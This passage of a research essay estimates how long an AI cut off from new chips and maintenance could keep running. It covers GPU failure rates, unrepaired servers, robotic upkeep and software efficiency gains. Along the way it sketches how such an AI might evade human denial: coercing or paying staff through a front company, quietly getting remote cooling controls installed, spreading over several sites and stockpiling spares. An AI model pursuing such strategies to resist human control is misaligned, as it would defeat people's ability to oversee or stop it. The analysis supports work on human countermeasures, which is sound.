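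Goedecke looked for the original interview. The post contained a screenshot, and Tech Fund had posted similar screenshots around the same time, some of them credited to Tegus, which pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer technical questions for investors. Goedecke accepts that the architect was probably real but points out that people in these interviews have a reason to sound confident about things they don't know well. The architect was also less definite than later versions of the claim, saying "I think the lifespan will be three years at most" under constant heavy use. An engineer who knew Google's actual failure rate would probably have given it.

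If the claim were true, it would matter a great deal for chip denial. Even if the median life were as long as two years, an AI would lose 29% of its remaining chips each year, assuming a constant failure rate. If nearly every GPU failed within three years of use, denying replacements would constrain the AI within three years.

Cloud companies' statements are strong evidence against a three-year limit. Google has said it has eight-year-old TPUs in production at full utilization. In February 2026 the chief executive of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, said the company had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia began making A100s in 2020, so the oldest were then about six years old. Goedecke also found an online commenter who reported that less than 20% of the GPUs in a university cluster had failed in six years, which would be under 4% a year.

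None of these statements gives a reliable attrition rate. Google's eight-year-old TPUs show that some chips last that long, but Google didn't say how many others had failed. AWS could keep every A100 server in service and still be replacing GPUs inside them. Goedecke acknowledges that it may have a stock of unused A100s to swap in, which would run out under chip denial.

### Why chips age

Physical damage builds up in several parts of a GPU. In the wiring, the current slowly pushes metal atoms out of place, a process called electromigration. Over years, this can open a gap in a wire or pile up enough metal to touch the next wire. Higher currents and temperatures speed it up.

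Transistors age too. Electric charge gets trapped in the thin insulating layer that controls each one, so the transistor needs more voltage to switch and switches more slowly. Chip designers leave a margin for this. Once a chip has used up its margin, it makes mistakes at its rated speed, though it may still work at a lower speed. An AI short of chips could therefore keep some aging ones in service by slowing them down, though they would do less computing. The insulating layer can also break down completely, and slowing the chip won't repair that.

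Solder fatigue affects the joints between the chip package and its circuit board. The two expand by different amounts when heated, so each cycle of heating and cooling strains the solder, which eventually cracks. Loose connections have similar effects. Computers on Delta lost contact with an A100 ten times, and Cui and colleagues note that such errors often come from a loose connection or from contacts damaged by repeated heating and cooling. A technician can sometimes fix this by reseating the GPU.

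Heat doesn't speed up all of these processes equally. Engineers commonly use an activation energy of around 0.9 electronvolts for electromigration in copper wiring. At that value, cooling a chip from 80°C to 60°C slows electromigration nearly sixfold, while the same cooling slows a process with an activation energy of 0.5 electronvolts by a factor of 2.7. Lower temperatures help less with solder, because changes in temperature cause most of its damage.

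Modern GPUs automatically adjust their voltage and frequency in response to heat. In the Llama 3 training run, Meta saw computing speed vary by 1% to 2% over the day because the GPUs made these adjustments in the midday heat.

This kind of damage builds up long before it causes a failure, so a constant failure rate measured in a chip's early years can badly understate later losses. Delta's GPUs showed no clear trend in errors over two and a half years, but we would expect that whether wear-out begins in year 6 or year 20. Heat may have caused the poorly placed GPUs on Titan to wear out early.

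### Physical life and economic life

Companies usually stop using a chip because it is no longer profitable to run, and there is now a public dispute over how their accounts reflect this. When a company buys a GPU, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, a practice called depreciation. A hypothetical $30,000 GPU would add $5,000 a year to expenses over six years, or $10,000 a year over three. The longer schedule makes current profits look higher.

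In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar argues that depreciation schedules of five or six years are too long. The investor Michael Burry and the writer Ed Zitron, among others, have raised similar concerns. Nvidia replies that chips have buyers after their first use. A GPU might spend a year or two training leading models, then run finished models for other customers, and finally do general scientific computing.

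Kshirsagar accepts the logic but doubts that the later buyers can absorb so many chips. Nvidia's data center sales exceeded $115 billion a year when he wrote, far more than those buyers spend, and a better generation arrives every 12 to 18 months. He notes that an H100 once rented for over $8 an hour but cost about $2.10 in December 2025, when an A100 cost about $1.35. He thinks these prices are little more than the cost of operation. He also cites an index that rates Nvidia's Blackwell generation about 25 times more efficient, so a company with limited electricity would rather use it for Blackwell chips.

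Goedecke uses a much smaller gap. By the figures he cites, a Blackwell B100 does five times the work of an A100 using twice the power, or 2.5 times the work per watt. He agrees that companies may have good reason to replace working GPUs, and says this is why Oak Ridge shut down Titan in favor of its successor, Summit. But a company that couldn't afford new chips could keep running its old ones at a profit.

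An AI under chip denial would be in much the same position as that company. Its old chips would use more electricity than new ones for the same work, which could matter if people also restricted its electricity supply. Kshirsagar and Nvidia disagree about the resale value of old chips, but both accept that people will still buy them. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts five to seven years, which is close to these depreciation schedules and may reflect how long a GPU is worth using rather than how long it physically works.

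Early retirement also explains why good evidence about old GPUs is scarce. Titan ran for seven years, and Summit, which had over 27,000 GPUs, ran for six. Both closed before most of their GPUs wore out. If AI companies replace their chips after five or six years, the records from today's data centers will stop at about the same age.

### A range for attrition

A defensible estimate is that 0.5% to 9% of GPUs are permanently lost each year during roughly their first six years. The low end is about the combined rate for Delta's A100s and H100s, which had six replacements in 1,342 GPU-years. The high end comes from counting every GPU and memory interruption in the Llama 3 run as a dead chip. That surely overstates that run's losses, but it allows for hotter sites and harder use. The worst-placed GPUs in Titan's bottom cage may have been lost at nearly that rate.

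A reasonable single guess is 2%, which is slightly above the loss among Titan's best-placed GPUs and below the 3 interruptions per 100 GPUs per year that processor and memory faults caused in Meta's later job. Even 9% is far below the break-even attrition of 45% or more that the estimates of training efficiency imply.

The range is a poor guide after about six years. The table shows what share of an initially new stock of chips would survive under several assumptions. The third row assumes a late loss of 15%, close to the figure for Titan's worst-placed GPUs.

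| Annual loss | Left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% throughout | 98% | 95% | 93% |
| 2% throughout | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 2% for six years, then 15% | 90% | 46% | 21% |
| 9% throughout | 62% | 39% | 24% |

By year 15, a stock of chips that loses 2% a year and then begins to wear out is smaller than one that loses 9% a year from the start. Anyone planning to withhold chips for a decade or more would therefore learn more from studying a few thousand eight-year-old GPUs under load than from another large study of new ones. AWS and Google apparently still have old chips in service, so they could probably publish much of this evidence.

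The low end of the range is based on six replaced GPUs at one well-cooled site, where the operators decided which GPUs were still worth keeping. All of these figures come from sites with technicians and spare parts. If repairs stopped, working GPUs would become unusable as the servers around them failed, so the AI's effective losses could be higher.

Newer chips could also be less reliable. H100s have been on the market for only about four years and Blackwell chips for less, so neither has reached the age at which some of Titan's GPUs began to fail quickly. Both use more power than Titan's GPUs did. Delta's H100s had more memory errors than its A100s, but far fewer errors in their control processors and links.

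## Data center upkeep and who could do it

A GPU is useful only while its server, power supply, cooling and usually its network also work. If people stopped servicing a site, many of the chips an AI lost would still be in good condition but unusable because their server had broken or the building had overheated.

GPUs mostly fail one at a time, but a failure in the equipment they share can stop thousands at once. Engineers guard against this by installing duplicates, which help far less when nobody repairs them. As an invented example, suppose a cooling system needs one pump and has two, each of which fails at random once every five years on average. If a technician fixes a broken pump within two days, both will be broken at the same time only about once in 2,300 years. If nobody fixes them, the system stops after 7.5 years on average. Even ten pumps running side by side would last only about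 15 years on average, because all ten can fail from the start.

### What a site needs to keep running

| Equipment | Usual upkeep | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection and transformers | Yearly inspection, replacement after decades | The site runs on its generators until the fuel is gone |
| Standby generators | A test run about once a month, new oil and filters about once a year | The next long grid outage stops the site |
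| Backup batteries | Replacement after 3 to 6 years (lead-acid) or 10 or more (lithium-ion) | Every brief grid fault crashes the servers |
| Cooling | New air filters every few months, regular water treatment, new pump and fan bearings after several years | Servers shut down within minutes |
| Network links | Cleaning, and replacement on failure | Work that spans many servers slows down or stops |
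| Storage drives | Replacement on failure | Data disappears unless another drive has a copy |

The intervals are rules of thumb, and manufacturers' schedules vary with the equipment and how hard it runs.

When the grid fails, batteries power the site briefly until diesel generators start. The generators then run until the fuel on site is gone, often within a day or two. A site can still run with worn-out batteries, but the AI would crash at every brief power interruption and have to reload its model from storage. It could tolerate this if everything restarted automatically. A failed transformer is much worse, since even a willing buyer can wait more than a year for a large one.

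Cooling failures leave the least time to respond. A megawatt of computing equipment gives off enough heat to warm 5,000 cubic meters of air, roughly the volume of a large server hall, by 10°C a minute. Walls and metal absorb some of that heat, but not for long. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft to create team dedicated to data center automation and robotics* describes an outage at a Microsoft site in Australia where a dip in grid power tripped the cooling units, though nothing had worn out. Too few staff were on site to restart the units, so an automatic system shut down servers to protect them from the heat. An AI that expected to lose its staff could prepare for this by having someone install remote controls on the cooling units, which would look like an ordinary improvement.

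Skipping routine maintenance would make breakdowns more common, though perhaps not dramatically. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023) cites an estimate that regular preventive maintenance, such as replacing backup batteries before they fail, can avoid 30% to 40% of system timeouts caused by hardware. A site that stopped this maintenance would then have about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many of these timeouts.

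Network faults tend to slow work before they stop it. They matter most in training, where many GPUs constantly exchange results. A copy of a model that fits in one server can run without a connection to other servers, although the AI would need some outside connection to act on anything.

Storage is the easiest part to protect. GPU memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the AI needs its model on at least one working drive to start again. It could keep copies on many drives at several sites without noticeably reducing its computing power.

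### Servers without repair

*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports failure rates for Vela, a cluster on which IBM trains AI models. Hardware faults crashed about 2% of Vela's hosts each month, averaged over two years, and as many as 5% in the worst case. Each host is a server with eight GPUs, so these percentages are not comparable with failure rates for single chips.

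The main cause was failure of the board that holds the GPUs. Less often, the fast links between the GPUs or the switch that connects them failed. In both cases IBM had to take the server out of the cluster, and the vendor usually fixed or replaced it. IBM's own staff could replace failed memory modules, which got those servers back into service sooner.

If every crash permanently disabled a server, a data center would lose 22% of its servers in a year at a crash rate of 2% a month, and 46% at 5% a month. IBM keeps about 10% of its servers in reserve to replace failed ones. Without repairs, that reserve would last five months at the average rate of 2% a month.

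These figures overstate what an AI would lose, because some servers may have crashed more than once and a broken board can leave most of its eight GPUs unharmed. But 22% a year is more than twice the 9% at the high end of the range for GPUs alone, so the AI could lose much more computing to broken servers than to dead chips.

Software gains could still offset these losses for as long as the gains continued. Software would have to get 1.27 times as much work out of each server every year to offset an annual loss of 22%, and 1.85 times as much to offset a loss of 46%. Both are below the yearly factor of 2.8 that Ho and colleagues estimated for training.

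Many faults on Vela didn't need a technician. The most frequent was a slowdown in the links between devices inside a server, and resetting the device, often by restarting the virtual machine, fixed at least 95% of cases. Other small faults did disproportionate harm. In one training job on 768 GPUs, a power card failed in one of the 96 servers. As a protective response, the server cut the power to each of its GPUs from 400 watts to about 150, which made it three times slower. The other servers had to wait for it, so the whole job slowed by almost as much. The engineers restored the job's speed by removing the server from it. Software could have removed the server too, but the server would have stayed at a third of its speed until someone replaced the card.

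### A data center that nobody touched

In spring 2018, Microsoft lowered a steel tube filled with dry nitrogen and containing 864 ordinary servers to the seafloor off Scotland's Orkney Islands, and left it there for two years with no human access. Microsoft's *Project Natick* reports a failure rate one-eighth that of a control group on land. TechRadar's *Goodbye Natick Microsoft has given up on one of its coolest projects* counts six failures among 855 servers underwater (0.7%) and eight among 135 on land (5.9%).

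With so few failures, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 25. The absolute failure rate matters more here, and it was only about 0.35% a year in a place no technician could reach. Microsoft's engineers suspect it helped that nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and that nobody was around to bump into the servers. Maintenance staff may therefore cause some of the failures in a normal data center.

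At such "lights-out" sites, Microsoft planned to take failed servers offline and replace all the servers about every five years. An AI could keep taking failed servers offline indefinitely, but it couldn't replace the full set under chip denial.

The trial is weaker evidence about AI servers. The equipment predated the A100, and IBM's GPU servers crashed about eight times as often as Microsoft's land servers failed. Cold seawater cooled the equipment. People on shore ran the grid that powered it, so Microsoft learned little about how long a site could supply its own power. The trial also ended before most kinds of wear would show. Microsoft has since dropped underwater data centers, although the head of its cloud operations said the project had worked.

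Designers of orbital data centers, which people also can't easily reach, expect far more maintenance. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) conservatively allows for 323 to 349 standard service operations a year for each megawatt, or nearly one a day, along with 2.9 to 4 tonnes of hardware. This allowance is for refreshing the equipment, so it may include replacing parts that still work. The design also needs robots that can rescue other robots and, at larger scale, depots, repair facilities and technical staff.

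On Earth, an AI running 10,000 accelerators at 700 watts each might use 10 to 14 megawatts in total. At the orbital rate, its site would need about 9 to 13 service operations a day, which a small crew could manage.

### Ways to slow the losses

An AI with more chips than it needs could give up some computing to make its hardware last longer. The simplest method is to run the chips more slowly. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, so cutting the speed by 20% and the voltage by 10% reduces that power by about 35%. Using less power keeps the chip cooler, and a drop of 20°C can slow some kinds of damage by a factor of three to six. Deep cuts are less efficient. For example, the emergency setting on IBM's servers reduced power by a little over 60% but reduced output by about two thirds.

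The AI could also leave most of its chips switched off. The main kinds of electrical wear need current or voltage, so a dry, unpowered chip should age very slowly and may well last for decades. Suppose that nearly all chips wear out after eight years of use but don't age in storage. An AI with ten times as many chips as it needs could use one tenth at a time and keep running for 80 years. But it would give up nine tenths of its possible output, which an AI that was fighting people or trying to build factories might be unwilling to do.

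Even in storage, batteries lose capacity, lubricants dry out and some capacitors deteriorate. Still, spares are much more useful if they are kept unpowered until needed than if they run alongside the original. Ten pumps used one after another would last 50 years on average, compared with 15 if they all ran together, as long as the idle ones didn't deteriorate and something could switch over to them.

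Reusing parts could save many broken servers. Suppose a server has five kinds of parts, and 90% of each kind survive some period, independently of one another. Only 59% of the servers would still have all five parts working, but perfectly recombining the surviving parts would let 90% of the servers run. In practice, the parts would have to be compatible, and some would break while being moved. Swapping parts loses little output, mainly because servers are switched off during the work, but it requires skilled manual work.

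Software can work around a failed accelerator without anyone repairing the hardware. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system at Huawei that does this for mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. When an accelerator fails, the system moves its work to healthy ones and rebuilds the connections without it. In a test with the model DeepSeek V3 on 80 accelerators, this took 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for a full restart.

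If the failed chip held the only copy of some experts, the system can load them from a drive onto another chip or continue without them. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 lost little accuracy when 1/32 of its experts were missing. The lasting loss of output is generally about the failed chip's share, which was 1/80 in the test. The system handles only one failed accelerator at a time, so it doesn't cover several servers failing at once.

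### How many people a site needs

Data centers employ few people relative to the value of their equipment. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an analysis that puts typical staffing at an AI data center at 15 to 300 people. Meta expects its $50 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana to have about 1,000 permanent jobs.

An AI could threaten these people or pay them, and if it ran the site through an ordinary company, most of them wouldn't need to know they were working for an AI. Outside contractors would also keep answering service calls as long as someone paid them. To withhold service, people would have to find out which sites the AI was using and then persuade or compel the staff to leave.

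Data center staff cannot make every repair on their own. IBM relied on the vendor to handle most of its failed GPU boards, and the vendor relies on spare parts. Without new parts, technicians could still clean filters, restart equipment and move working parts between servers.

### Robots in data centers

Robots can already do a narrow part of this work, usually with people nearby. Microsoft's *CRAFT*, a page about its robotics team, describes a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 chips. Cables are particularly difficult because they bend, overlap and hide the sockets. In another experiment, one arm pushed cables aside with a tool modeled on chopsticks while a second arm plugged in a transceiver, the small module that connects a cable to a machine. Microsoft still describes a fully automated data center as a vision.

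Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Research details early stage modular robotics for data centers* quotes Microsoft's researchers as saying that neither humanoid robots nor grippers modeled on a hand suit most tasks in a data center. The researchers propose several specialized machines, and hardware that those machines can handle easily. An AI that took over existing sites would have hardware designed for human hands.

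Meta is testing robots at several sites. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reported in September 2026 that the tasks include power cycling (switching a server off and on) and making network connections. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians*, a Kinova robotic arm does the power cycling, and ABB machines reseat components at a site in Ohio. The robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. A Meta worker said a successful cable-swapping system could eliminate up to 80% of the workload in some roles.

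That estimate comes from one worker and covers only some jobs. Even if it is right, the remaining 20% could include the repairs a site needs to keep running. For example, a robot that can swap cables is little help with a leaking coolant pipe or a burned-out transformer.

### The dispute over self-sufficiency

An AI with robots that could maintain one data center would still be far from self-sufficient, because it would also need power plants, mines and chip factories that run without people. In their 2026 debate, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI was likely within 10 years, while Lee thought it was unlikely even within 20. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

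Lee and Cotra disagree about what holds robots back. Lee thinks robots' bodies are not good enough, especially their hands. Human hands have many touch sensors and move very precisely, so people can pick up fragile objects without crushing them. Cotra thinks the larger problem is the software that controls robots, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. She points out that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. If she is right, an AI that learned to control existing robots could make them all useful at once. If Lee is right, someone would first have to design and manufacture better robots, and people could prevent that more easily.

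Lee's other objection is that robots break. A human body can work for decades, but a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor fails would not be worth using. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with human abilities to at least 100 million cheap, repairable robots. Sidewalk delivery robots worked well when he first saw them, but six years later they were still not everywhere.

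This seems a strong objection to an AI running the whole economy but a weaker one to an AI maintaining a few buildings. Lee himself says that if a thousand robots were enough, an AI could manage with ones that broke down every week by repairing or replacing them. A single data center needs about a thousand workers or fewer. But a robot that breaks weekly uses up motors and sensors quickly, and people who withheld chips would presumably withhold those too. The AI would need a large store of parts, or its robots might wear out long before its GPUs did.

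Lee and Cotra also disagree about how much unwritten knowledge matters. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on such work because automating it is profitable. This would help an AI only if it happened before the conflict began. She also expects more capable systems to learn unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and by trial and error. Data center work is more standardized than chipmaking, and Microsoft and Meta are already building robots for it, so missing know-how would probably delay an AI less there.

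Cotra suggests that AI systems with millions of robots might eventually need only thousands of people to do the odd jobs the robots couldn't, while Lee thinks the number would be more like tens of millions. In Cotra's scenario, these people wouldn't need special skills, because the AI could watch through cameras on their heads and direct them through earpieces. Lee's reason for the higher number is that people have to be present wherever the work is, such as at a particular mine in Chile or at the top of a telephone pole, even if machines do 99% of it.

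Cotra's own guess for the present is also tens of millions, and Lee accepts it, so they disagree about how fast the number will fall. Lee also agrees that an AI could run a society through willing human workers a decade or more before robots could replace them. Cotra warns that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to support an AI takeover. Keeping a single data center in service already takes that few people on site.

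Cotra expects companies in the AI industry to automate the physical work within about two years of it becoming possible. If she is right, people who wanted to keep the option of withholding service would have to decide early which jobs to leave to humans and accept higher costs.

### Chip factories run by AI

The most advanced chip factories have already automated most of the moving and processing of silicon wafers. People mostly maintain and repair the machines, so an AI trying to run a factory would face the same maintenance problem as in a data center, but the equipment is more delicate and mistakes would do more damage. Lee makes a similar point when he asks how much faster these factories would run without people.

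A very capable AI would probably speed up the growth of chip production only modestly in its first few years, even with good robots. It could plan factories and analyze defects far faster than people. But a wafer can take months to process, and engineers have to run many real wafers to find out why chips fail, since no simulation captures how thousands of processing steps affect one another. It also takes time to assemble and test new machines and for concrete to harden.

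A small output could be enough to replace the AI's losses, but each wafer would still take just as long to make. An AI that took over a working factory and kept its staff would start with most of these problems solved. One that had to build its own factory would need enough working accelerators to last through years of construction and failed attempts.

### Withholding service and withholding chips

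Denying an AI maintenance can affect it much sooner than denying it new chips. The table uses the earlier example of an AI that holds 100,000 accelerators and needs 10,000. For chips, it uses the high end of the estimated range, and it counts every crash at IBM's rates as a lost server.

| Losses | Runs short with no software gains | With software gains of up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only, 9% a year | 24 years | 49 years |
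| Unrepaired servers, 2% a month | 9.5 years | 19 years |
| Unrepaired servers, 5% a month | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |

A failure of shared equipment could stop a site much sooner than any of these. If the site's cooling stopped and nobody could restart it, the AI would lose the use of every chip there within minutes, however efficient its software was. It would then need another site, so it would have good reason to spread itself over several beforehand.

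Human workers take away much of this advantage. A paid or coerced crew could keep the cooling running and build working servers from parts of broken ones, so the AI's losses would be closer to those from chip failures alone. But the crew could not make new accelerators, so control of chip factories and spare parts would still matter, on the slower timescale in the table's first row.

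## How fast software reduces the chips needed

An AI that is cut off from new chips has already been trained, so it mainly needs chips to run on. It would need chips for training only if it wanted to change itself or build a successor. Most estimates of software progress, including Ho and colleagues' factor of 2.8 a year, measure the efficiency of training. The number of chips needed to run a finished model is harder to measure and probably falls more slowly.

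### Where the savings come from

Better training methods and data let a developer reach a given ability with less computing. These savings don't apply to a model that has already been trained, so they help the AI only if it trains a new one, such as a smaller model that does the same work.

Smaller models need fewer chips to run. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that a model produces, a chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers in its file, from memory and do arithmetic with them. Fewer parameters mean less reading and less arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 350 gigabytes, which takes at least five accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, from a 14-gigabyte file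 on one desktop graphics card. According to the research group Epoch AI, gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

One way to make a small model is to train it to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. Another is to train it for much longer, which takes more computing than training a larger model to the same level of ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more computing in training cuts the computing needed to run the model roughly tenfold. An AI with spare chips could do this extra training early and need fewer chips afterward.

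Lower-precision arithmetic stores each parameter in fewer bits. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of models, each pair made up of a 16-bit and an 8-bit version of the same model. The 8-bit versions used 27% less energy on average, and the typical score barely changed. They also take up half the memory. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model shrinks from 438 to 220 gigabytes (in binary units), so its parameters fit on three H100s instead of six, not counting working memory.

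How much this saves depends on the chips. H100s can do 8-bit arithmetic directly, but in Yang and Armour's tests they had to convert Nvidia's 4-bit format back to 16 bits before calculating. GPUs from the A100's generation had to convert both formats. An AI confined to old chips would therefore save as much memory but less time. It also couldn't keep halving the number of bits for long.

Faster code gets more work out of the same chip running the same model. Much of the gain comes from batching, or handling many requests together so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. When Yang and Armour gave a server with eight H100s one request at a time, it produced tokens 11 times more slowly than under a full load, but its power use fell only by a factor of 1.5. An AI that runs hundreds of copies at once therefore needs far fewer chips per copy than one that runs a single copy. But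 commercial services already use batching, so an AI that took over a well-run data center would gain little more from it.

Reasoning, in which a model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, reduces the compute needed for training but increases the compute needed to run the model. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models reached the same scores on some tests with roughly a tenth of the training compute. Yang and Armour tested 44 model configurations with reasoning on and off, and found that turning it on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the typical score by 4.5 points out of 100. Eight configurations scored lower with reasoning on, partly because long answers ran into the length limit. Counting only training compute would therefore make reasoning look like a large efficiency gain, even though an AI that relied on it would need more chips.

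| Source of savings | Chips for training | Chips for running |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods and data | Fewer | Fewer only if the AI moves to a smaller new model |
| Distillation or longer training | More, unless a suitable teacher already exists | Fewer |
| Lower precision | Fewer, where training tolerates it | Fewer |
| Faster code | Fewer | Fewer |
| Longer reasoning | Fewer for a given score | More |

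Lower precision and faster code leave the AI essentially the same, but moving to a smaller model replaces it with a successor that might not share its aims. The AI would then face a version of the alignment problem that people face with it. An AI unwilling to take that risk would save chips more slowly than the estimates below imply, because most of those estimates compare different models.

### Estimates for training

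Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of 231 language models held fixed how well a model predicts text. The researchers fitted equations that predicted this performance from a model's size, training data and date, and treated the effect of the date as software progress. Epoch AI's summary attributes 5% to 40% of the overall improvement to better algorithms and the rest to more computing and data.

The study covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or to reason. It also assumes that all developers had equally good software at any given time. If developers with better methods also tend to train larger models, or smaller ones, the study will attribute the gains to the wrong cause. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since acknowledged that the true growth rate could be as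 much as nine times slower, which would mean a factor of only about 1.1 a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and most become too easy within a few years, so a single one can't track progress for long. The researchers put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with this formula:

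expected score = 1 / (1 + e^[−α(C − D)])

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The fitted capabilities were 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 1.6 and an α of 1, GPT-4 would score 50% and GPT-5 would score 74%.

The researchers estimated efficiency by combining these capabilities with release dates and estimates of training compute. Their main method implies that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed capability falls by a factor of 6 a year. An ordinary regression gives a factor of 20, and direct comparisons between models give a central estimate of 10, with individual results ranging from 2 to 400.

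The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. This is the relevant kind of training progress for an AI denied chips, because the AI already has the capability and could produce the data to teach a smaller model.

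Scher used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, he selected the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through their compute and release dates. The estimated yearly reduction in the compute needed ranged from 2-fold at a score of 50 to 30,000-fold at a score of 45. The 30,000-fold figure is an extrapolation to a full year from a drop over only about seven months.

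He combined the levels in two ways. Averaging the slopes on a logarithmic scale, with weights he chose by judgment, gives a factor of 57, and the median gives 16. Without the line for 45, the weighted average falls to about 25, while the median hardly changes.

In the comments on the full post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of computing, so later models could match them with much less. Scher removed both and got 44 for the weighted average and 16 for the median, and the critic accepted that the claim was wrong. The critic's other objections, that developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks and that reasoning shifts computing from training to running the model, are harder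 to answer. Even so, the critic forecast that the computing needed to reach one high score would fall nearly thirteenfold in a year.

| What the training estimate holds fixed | Yearly factor | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.8 to 5.3 (95%), or 1.5 to 64 with updated data |
| Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6 | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| Index score, 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 | Scher expects 20 for the following year, 2 to 200 (80%) |

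### How much comes from better data

In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess was that software progress in training, including post-training, was about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Epoch AI's list of its work, *AI software progress*, runs to September 2026 and includes no later estimate of the overall rate.

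Ho also finds rates like this suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training had become 10 times more efficient each year, it would have become about a million times more efficient between them, yet their designs are not very different. He thinks most of the improvement came from better data. Developers used to train models on raw web pages, but they now filter those pages heavily and add text written by other models, much of it aimed at the tasks they want the new model to do well. They also spend billions of dollars on data.

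Distillation is an extreme case of better data. DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% as much computing for training.

This example shows that the method of measurement can greatly change the rate reported for the same advance. DistilBERT came out about a year after BERT, so a study of training compute would report a gain of 33 times in a year. If the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its number of parameters, a study of running compute would report a gain of only 1.7 times. If the training study also counted the compute used to train BERT, it would find no saving, because the developers needed BERT first. An AI that used itself as the teacher would already have been trained, so it would not need that compute again.

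Ho's other explanation is that some improvements save more as models get larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared modern transformers with the older LSTM design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 arithmetic operations of training and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times, or 2.23 times a year. Developers would have gained much of this by training larger models, even without new ideas. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the result for large models depends on a 100,000-fold extrapolation.

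Ho doesn't think either explanation fully accounts for the numbers. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress. Models also improved in the year before he wrote, without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

Better data would only indirectly help an AI short of chips. It can make a model of the same size more capable, so a developer can match the old ability with a smaller model. As with DistilBERT, this may save much less compute in running the model than in training it.

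### Prices as a guide to running costs

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how quickly the cost of running a model with a given benchmark score falls. They combined scores from Epoch AI with prices from April 2024 onward. Their largest sample covers 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. To account for newer models' longer answers, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used on the whole test by the price per token. They then used a regression to separate the effect of time from that of the score.

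Prices for the best-value models fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on the science and mathematics tests. Software explains only part of this decline, because companies may also cut their profit margins, and newer chips do more work per dollar. To limit the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to these models, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They then divided the yearly price decline for these models by the yearly improvement in hardware, which left a factor of about 3 a year for software.

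The result depends heavily on which models they count, as their figures for GPQA Diamond show.

| Models counted | Yearly fall in price | After removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value models, all kinds | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Best-value models, open-weight only | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Every open-weight model | 1.2 | 0.85 |

A factor of 0.85 means the cost of a given score rose slightly. If an AI needed 1,000 chips, two years of progress at a factor of 3.2 a year would reduce that to 96, while two years at 0.85 would raise it to 1,384. The second row excludes models that an earlier model beat on both price and score. The third row keeps them, including those built for speed or another purpose.

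The best-value figure seems closer to what an AI under chip denial would achieve, because the AI would look for the most efficient way to do its work and could ignore wasteful designs. The figure's 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8. On the mathematics test, the same method gives 3.3, with an interval from 1.4 to 7.9.

The adjustment for hardware may be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, so they divided by 1.43. Tadepalli puts the hardware gain at about 1.3 times a year. Using that figure would raise the software factor from 3.2 to 3.5, a small difference compared with the width of the interval.

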